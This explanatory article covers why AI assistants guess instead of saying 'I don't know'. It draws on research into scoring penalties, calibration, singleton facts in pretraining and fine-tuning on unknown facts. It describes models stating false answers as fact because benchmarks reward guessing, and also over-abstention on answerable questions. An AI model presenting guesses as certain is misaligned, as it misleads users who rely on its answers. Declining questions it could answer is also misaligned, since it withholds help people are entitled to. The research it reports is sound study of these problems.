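# Why AI assistants rarely say "I don't know", and how their training leads them to guess

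## What it means for a model to decline, and when it should

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and other AI assistants are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An assistant that does not know the answer to a question can say so, but it often gives a specific, fluent and false answer instead, and the wording does not show that it is false. Research on why this happens covers each stage of training and the tests developers use to compare finished models.

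For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in May 2025, telling it to give a day and month only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts (03-07, 15-06 and 01-01), all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three assistants for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but the wrong year. DeepSeek's R1 named Harvard, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout named MIT. None of the three searched the web.

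A few hand-picked prompts cannot show how often this happens. The birthday prompt is still a clear example because it gave the model the option not to answer. The model gave three incompatible dates in a row, which suggests that it assigned no single date a high probability.

### Terms

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, defines the word in nearly the same way. Some researchers reserve it for statements with no basis in the prompt or the training data. Their definition excludes a popular misconception that a model repeats because it appeared often in the training data, while the broader definition includes it.

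Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer because of uncertainty, most plainly by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer. It gives three grounds for refusing: the question may be ambiguous or concern something no one could know, the model may lack the knowledge, or the answer may conflict with human values, for instance by endangering someone. The third ground has nothing to do with uncertainty, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may well be able to give the recipe. Refusing a harmful request is therefore not abstention in the narrow sense. The two are easy to confuse in data because both can be worded as "I can't help with that" and, as the survey notes, researchers often find abstentions by matching key words.

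Some replies also fall between answering and declining. A reply can decline and then guess anyway ("I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..."), or it can give a vaguer, safer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of a date. Most experiments on short factual questions ignore these distinctions and sort each reply as correct, wrong or declined, which is crude but makes counting possible.

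The opposite fault, over-abstention, is declining a question the model could have answered correctly. A model that outputs "I don't know" to every prompt never hallucinates, but nobody would want it. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless the number of correct answers is reported with it.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, then answering earns, on average,

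$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-L) = p - (1-p)L.$$

Declining earns exactly 0. Answering is the better choice when p is larger than (1 − p)L, and collecting the terms in p gives

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

The quantity t is the confidence threshold, the chance of being right above which answering pays. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of success beats silence. With a penalty of 1 it is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Read backwards, the same formula gives the penalty that enforces a chosen threshold, L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues use it in this direction. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which is a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

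The confidence at which answering becomes better than leaving a blank depends only on the spacing between the scores for a right answer, a blank and a mistake. An exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, half a point for a blank and nothing for a mistake has the same 50% threshold as one that gives 1, 0 and −1. Some human exams have long scored blanks above mistakes, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

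The rule for when a model should decline is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern recognition, where a machine either assigns an input, such as a scanned character, to a class or rejects it as too doubtful. Under the optimum rule, the machine rejects an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a fixed cut-off. No other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. Raising the cut-off reduces errors but increases rejections, so the designer sets it according to how harmful each is.

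An invented example shows the size of the trade. A model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 95% sure of its answer, on the other 40 it is 20% sure, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 57 of the first group right and 8 of the second, so 65 right and 35 wrong. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. The scores under different penalties are these:

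| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Score if it always answers | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −250 | 30 |

Guessing on the doubtful questions adds 8 true answers and 32 false ones, so guessing and declining score the same when a false answer loses a quarter of the points a true one gains. If the penalty is smaller, guessing scores higher. A test that counts only correct answers has no penalty, so the model with 35 false answers outscores the model with 3.

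The cautious policy also makes the model decline some questions it would have got right. There are 8 of these among the 40 declined questions, and they are over-abstentions by the definition above. The model could not have picked them out in advance, because its confidence was 20% on all 40. Some over-abstention is therefore part of a sound policy, and a count above zero does not by itself show that a model declines too often.

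The arithmetic also assumes that every mistake is equally serious. In the table, a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose each count as one error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores this difference. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. The correct threshold for an assistant therefore depends on how it is used.

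### Accurate confidence

Chow's rule compares p with a cut-off, so it works only as well as the model estimates p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, separate cut-offs for each class give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than a single cut-off does. A language model that is overconfident about, say, minor biographies but not about chemistry would presumably have the same problem.

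The rule requires answer calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it holds at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. For a language model, "confidence" can be the probability it assigns to an answer, a percentage it states in words, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. These can differ, so a measurement of one may not apply to another.

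For declining to be useful, a model's confidence has to be calibrated and also has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose the model in the example had 65% confidence in each of its 100 answers. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 65 of them are right, but its confidence would not distinguish the 60 good answers from the 40 poor ones. With a penalty of 1, it would answer everything and score 30 instead of 54.

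Even when a model's confidence does both, the model may not act on it. The always-answering model and the declining model in the table have identical confidence on every question, but only the declining model uses it to decide whether to answer. A model can give a date a 20% chance of being correct, be right about such dates exactly 20% of the time, and still state the date as though it were certain.

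### How developers make an assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents in a shorter run. This produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

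Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect example prompts with written answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. If the examples include replies that decline, the model can learn to imitate those too.

In preference training, human or AI raters compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers as the raters would. The assistant then generates answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It needs no reward model, and *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the assistant also doesn't have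 to generate new answers during training. Both methods move the model towards answers that raters prefer, which may or may not include admissions of ignorance.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the model generates several candidate answers to a question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. Designers can choose a different reward, but in this basic form "I don't know" fails the check and earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. This is the scoring in the top row of the table, with L = 0, except that the scores now shape the model directly.

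Real pipelines are less tidy than this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so their base model had already been trained on some assistant-like text before fine-tuning began. They also trained one variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no fine-tuning or preference stage. Any comparison of a model before and after assistant training therefore depends on what the developers included in base training. Base training also took up most of the schedule for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 of roughly 56 days, while all the later stages together took about nine.

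### Where the fault could lie

If developers deduct a full point for each error, two different faults could explain the earlier model's 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones. The model might have 20% confidence in each of its 40 doubtful answers and give them anyway. Or it might have 90% confidence in each, in which case it is applying Chow's rule correctly to inaccurate confidence estimates. The replies would be the same, but the faults need different remedies. In the first case, the model needs only an incentive to decline, and could improve without learning any new facts. In the second, no reasonable threshold will help until its confidence comes down.

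Here, a model has a "false belief" when it assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. The term doesn't imply that models have minds. Does assistant training create false beliefs, or does it only lead the model to state ones it would otherwise withhold?

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces the errors, and that later stages fail to remove them because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. But they also cite evidence that preference training has reduced certain falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. A survey by Wen and colleagues describes studies in which fine-tuning made models decline questions they should have answered. The survey found no research on abstention during pretraining.

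## Facts seen only once, and why pretraining already produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, argue that pretraining would produce errors like the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai even from text with no false statements. Models do repeat some of the mistakes in their training text, but DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to have copied these, because all three dates would have had to be in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a base model errs. For facts like birthdays, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear in the training data exactly once.

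Any such proof has to account for models that never err, such as one that always declines or one that recites a random training document. Kalai and colleagues point out that both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution the training text was drawn from. A model that matched it perfectly wouldn't err either, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem therefore covers models that match the distribution fairly well after seeing a finite sample.

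### Using a language model as a classifier

The proof turns a question about generating text into one about sorting valid texts from errors. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divides it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training data follow a probability distribution, p, that gives errors zero probability. The model learns its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

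Kalai and colleagues call the sorting task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts are valid ones from p, and the other half are uniformly random errors. A language model can take this test without further training, since it already assigns every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test texts that the rule gets wrong, Theorem 1 is

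$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The rule can go wrong by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting one adds that much to the misclassification rate. But the rule accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate.

The rule can also reject valid text. Suppose 30% of real text falls below the cut-off. All real text is valid, so the rule misclassifies that 30%, which adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv because real text is only half the test. If the model imitates the data well, about 30% of its own output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the cut-off, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, close to 30% of the model's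 output, must be errors, which is again about twice the 15 points.

The correction |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". For a true-or-false question the ratio is 1 and the bound is useless, so the paper treats multiple choice separately.

The other correction, δ, measures how well the model imitates its data at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the model's output to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| and the share of real text for which it does the same. Anyone who can sample from both can estimate it. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. Their argument considers multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by the same factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum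 to 1. At a factor of 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to the factor has size δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change to the factor in one direction would lower the loss, so training still has an easy improvement to make. This is a good reason to expect a small δ, though not a measurement of it in a real model.

A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model cannot answer "I don't know" and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the true one, and err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing lies above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

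### Counting one-off facts

Estimating a model's error rate on a whole class of facts requires knowing how often it will encounter a fact it could not have learned. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already worked this out for a simpler setting, without prompts or abstentions. They call a fact arbitrary if no rule determines whether it is true, such as a woman having eaten a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They call an inequality such as 17 < 252395 systematic, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong.

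For arbitrary facts, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be something new is the share of the sample made up of things that occur exactly once. This is because an observation removed at random from the sample is new relative to the rest if and only if it occurred once. The estimate is good for large samples. With a million observations, the paper's supplement guarantees that it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth, with 99% probability.

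Kalai and colleagues adapt the idea to questions and answers. A singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once, not counting replies that decline. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. In their model of arbitrary facts, each prompt has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of equally likely candidates. Theorem 3 states that with at least 99% probability

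$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c.

Suppose the training data contain 10 million birthday statements, and 2 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, so by Turing's estimate, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern someone whose birthday isn't in the data. A model that imitates its data will still give a date for those people, because the birthday statements in its data give dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. We should therefore expect errors on about 20% of birthday prompts, provided the prompts have the same mix of famous and obscure people as the data. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would see more errors.

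The number of singletons indicates how many other birthdays the model has never seen. The errors needn't fall on the singletons themselves, because a model could in principle memorise every birthday it has seen even once.

"At least 20%" is also a slight simplification. The third term of the formula subtracts about 12 percentage points when N is a million and about half a point when N is a billion. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for an N of a million and 19% for a billion. The 20% singleton rate is an illustration, not a count from a real corpus.

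Country capitals are at the other extreme. They all appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound does not imply any errors. In practice, models rarely get them wrong.

### Why "I don't know" in the data doesn't help

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't necessarily fix this. Theorem 3 counts "I don't know" as a valid response and allows any number of such responses in the data. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate nearly matches the lower bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. For a prompt with no answer in the data, it says "I don't know" as often as that response follows the prompt in real text, and otherwise picks a candidate answer at random. If people writing about an obscure person's birthday say 30% of the time that they don't know it, this model declines 30% of the time and invents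 a date the other 70%.

In ordinary text, whether a writer admits ignorance depends on what that writer knows. An obituary writer knows the date of birth and states it. A model that imitates obituaries will also state a date, even if it has never seen the correct one. To say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, the model would have to depart from the pattern in its data, and the pretraining objective doesn't encourage this.

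### Two meanings of calibration

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They are referring to δ, the theorem's measure of calibration, which compares what the model outputs with what the data contain at a single cut-off. Answer calibration is a different measure that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The quotation therefore doesn't imply that a trustworthy assistant must misjudge its own confidence.

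An assistant may give each date a probability of 1/365 for a person it has never read about, and therefore decline to answer. Its answer calibration is perfect. But if real text about such people states a date 90% of the time, the assistant outputs "I don't know" ten times as often as it appears in the data, and δ is 0.9. Setting err to zero in Theorem 1 shows that δ must be at least 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| for any model that makes no errors. This lower bound is close to 1 when the facts are unlearnable. If the model can tell valid answers from invalid ones, as with capitals or spelling, err_iiv is near zero and the model can be both accurate and calibrated.

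A large δ does not guarantee accuracy, though. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong date is always wrong, but it also has a δ of 1.

### A test with controlled data

It is hard to count how often each fact appears in a web-sized corpus, so Miao and Kearns (2025) made their own training sets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in *PNAS* in 2026. They varied how often facts repeated, which let them directly control the rate of "monofacts", Kalai and Vempala's word for facts that appear exactly once.

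They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%, or half the monofact rate. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But they used the bound as a guide and did not check the inequality, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

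They then fine-tuned four small transformers (two T5 and two GPT-2 models) on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower rates again made fewer false statements. They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse, repeating 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. At a monofact rate of about 28%, this cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when prompted for a specific fact stayed about level, while that of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

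The theorem would lead us to expect this trade of calibration for fewer errors, but the result was uneven. On both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. The 40% figure also applies to text generated without a prompt, where the model can avoid errors by producing familiar facts more often. That doesn't help a user who asks about a particular obscure person. Because the training sets contained only facts, the experiment provides no evidence about abstention.

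Kalai and colleagues write that this work largely corroborates their account. The support is not entirely independent, since *PNAS* lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

### Errors the singleton rate doesn't explain

Made-up book and article references are among the best-known hallucinations, but facts seen only once are a poor explanation for them. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear in the training data several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Theorem 1 covers this case too, because a poor model also misclassifies. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten separate trials. The count follows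 from the spelling and isn't an arbitrary fact, so the likely reason is that the model processes tokens rather than letters. The theorem therefore explains more kinds of error than the singleton rate does, but it is less useful for prediction because the misclassification rate, err_iiv, isn't known in advance for most topics.

### What later training can change

Theorem 1 holds for any model, including finished assistants, but it forces errors only while δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards imitation. Later stages of training have other aims and can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a date, which makes δ larger. Kalai and Vempala warned in their earlier paper that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring the hallucination rate down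 to zero. The theorem explains why a base model invents birthdays but not why an assistant still does, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how benchmarks are scored.

The theory also suggests that the fault later stages inherit is guessing rather than inaccurate probabilities. For a birthday missing from its training data, the model that nearly attains the bound gives every date the same tiny probability, which is accurate. It still names a date because it generates text by sampling from those probabilities. However, the proof concerns an idealised learner, and a real base model may well put too much probability on some wrong date.

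## Fine-tuning on answers the model did not know

The people who write answers for supervised fine-tuning rarely know which facts the model learned in pretraining. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that training a model on answers that rely on facts it hasn't learned can teach it to make things up, even if every answer is true. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his examples. A training set might include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". The model already has that fact, so the example only teaches it to answer such questions. The set might also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer *Solo*. If the film was not in the pretraining data, the example teaches the model to name a film it has no information about.

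Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a post restating the talk, explains how training on one such answer could create a habit. The model might memorise the question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with any other question. Or it might learn something it can apply to other questions. Since it has no stored fact behind the answer, it can only learn to produce a plausible title. Leo Gao had raised a similar problem in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, noting that the human demonstrator may know more than the model.

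Under the same hypothesis, if demonstrators write "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could answer, imitating them teaches it to withhold what it knows. Goldberg warned that this could happen when developers train one model to copy another's replies, because the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

Some readers of the post were unconvinced. One pointed out that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning. Another noted that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it could add the missing fact just as pretraining does. A base model already invents birthdays, so the hypothesis matters only if fine-tuning makes the guessing worse or harder to remove.

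### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used short questions built from the Wikidata database, and first had to find out which answers the model knew. They put each question to it under ten prompts, each with a different set of four sample questions and answers. For each prompt they collected the model's top answer (always taking the most probable next token) and 16 randomly sampled answers. The resulting 170 answers put each question into one of four categories:

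| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
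| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

"Known" here means only that the model can produce the answer when prompted this way. The Unknown label was mostly accurate, since fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it reproduced every training answer. They tested its accuracy both then and at an early stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. The test questions did not overlap with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

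At the early stopping point, deleting the Unknown examples from the training set left test accuracy almost unchanged, because the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes through the training set, it had learned all the examples, and models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained without them. The gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

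A linear regression gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. In a set that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes, though these runs were among those used to fit the formula.

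The damage was much larger when a model was trained only on Unknown facts. It answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at early stopping but only 55.8% after 50 passes. For a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts, the figures were 98.7% and 98.4%.

Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For each Unknown example learned, the drop was a little over a third as large as on the kinds that were present. Training the model on where obscure places are could make it worse at naming who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers without a basis in what it knew, as Schulman had suggested.

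### Losing facts and losing the ability to decline

The main experiment measures a drop in accuracy on known facts, not a drop in willingness to decline. The model trained on the half-Unknown set answered 100% of the test questions at early stopping, when it had learned few of the Unknown facts, and 100% again after 50 passes, so its willingness to decline could not have fallen between those points. It probably answered every question because every training example had a substantive answer. Training only on known facts would presumably have the same effect, since that set wouldn't contain any "I don't know" either.

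Gekhman and colleagues came closer to the question of declining in a smaller experiment at the end of the paper. They took the half-Unknown set, replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know", and trained the model again. They report the share of questions it answered and its accuracy on those, which convert to these approximate results per 100 test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown facts | Stage | Right | Wrong | Declined |
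|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At early stopping, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones, so the relabelled model scores higher under any error penalty above roughly 0.2. The new labels also mostly prevented the damage from long training. Accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, though the model declined to answer slightly more questions.

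Both versions of the model were trained on the same questions. The version trained on the true answers never declined to answer, while the version trained on "I don't know" declined about two times in five. This is good evidence that the answers in the training data control whether a model declines, at least on a narrow set of questions in a fixed format.

### The answer a model falls back on

The relabelled model declined test questions that were not in its training data, so it must have learned some general rule for when to decline. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed one. For a familiar training question, the base model already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on the link. For an unfamiliar question there is no such link, but the model can still reduce its training loss by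 learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the answer or reward attached to example i, and 𝓛 is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the distribution P that minimises the sum matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. The model therefore falls back on a plausible date if the answers are all dates, and on "I don't know" if that is the answer to all of them.

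Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a set in which each letter was the right answer equally often. They fine-tuned another copy on a set in which the right answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C, in equal numbers. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

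They then trained three models on trivia questions. They trained the first to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the second to say "I don't know" only to unfamiliar questions, and it declined to answer more often as familiarity fell. They trained the third to say "I don't know" just as often, but to randomly chosen questions, and its rate of declining did not depend on familiarity.

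The third model rules out the idea that a model only needs to see enough examples of declining to answer. It also tests the converse of Schulman's hypothesis, because some of the questions it was trained to answer with "I don't know" were ones it could have answered. If it declined familiar questions as often as unfamiliar ones, it had learned to withhold answers it could have given.

In reinforcement learning, too, the scoring affected whether the model guessed. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and subtracted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined when declining scored zero. Under the second scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the answer is more than 60% likely to be right.

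Long answers are harder to relabel, because a biography can contain ten true statements and three false ones. For these, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and found that reward models also default to a blind guess. Their standard reward model was trained on text by GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, which included true statements that Llama 2 could not check, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. A second reward model, trained on Llama 2's own text, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not. An automatic fact-checker rated 47% of the statements in biographies true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after training with the standard reward model and 64% with the second one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

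One of the prompts asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an obscure puppet show. The model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which is partly wrong but contains far less invented detail.

### Newer models and a dispute about the cause

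Models newer than PaLM 2-S and Llama 2 also lose accuracy. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell to 78%. It stayed near 96% when the Unknown facts were left out. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by about 20 points in all three models.

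Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using invented people so they could control exactly what the model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on some of these people in extra pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about one attribute, such as the university, concerned people the model had never seen, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had learned about in pretraining.

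They trained for only three passes, and they report that the model needs about 20 to learn most of the facts. So early stopping may protect a model less well than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggested, at least when one kind of question is entirely unfamiliar. A few unknown facts did far more damage when the training data contained no known examples of the same attribute. This fits the blind guess, because if no training question about universities has a familiar answer, the model can ignore the person's name and still do as well as possible. Dang and colleagues found that the model's attention to the name weakened, and that a small amount of known material late in training restored it.

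Kaplan and colleagues propose instead that new facts overwrite old ones that resemble them. They taught the model up to a million false facts of the form "this place is in that country". Some of the places had invented but realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while random labels never lowered it by more than about 4. With 10,000 facts, they also tried partly random names, and the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

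They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which each place has a vector k. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of country y for Milan by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle .$$

Here η is the learning rate, each u is the vector of a possible answer, and ū is the average of these vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similarly the model represents the two places. If it is near zero, training on the new fact barely changes the scores for Milan, but if it is large, training on enough such facts can push the score for Greece above the score for Italy.

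Kaplan and colleagues argue that a learned habit of answering without knowledge should have done equal damage with both kinds of name, since the model saw just as many unknown facts. That is reasonable evidence against a habit that spreads to every question, but weaker evidence against the kind Kang and colleagues describe. A model can easily distinguish a random label from a city, so it could learn to guess for the labels and go on answering as before for real places. Kaplan and colleagues also say that the explanations are not mutually exclusive. They measured only accuracy on facts the model already knew, whereas Schulman was mainly worried about questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

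The two explanations lead to different remedies. If overwriting is the cause, developers can protect the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a frozen earlier copy, which cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts. But a model that keeps all its old facts can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. If the habit of guessing is the cause, developers have to change the answers to unfamiliar questions or leave those questions out. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta used this approach for Llama 3, matching its instruction examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

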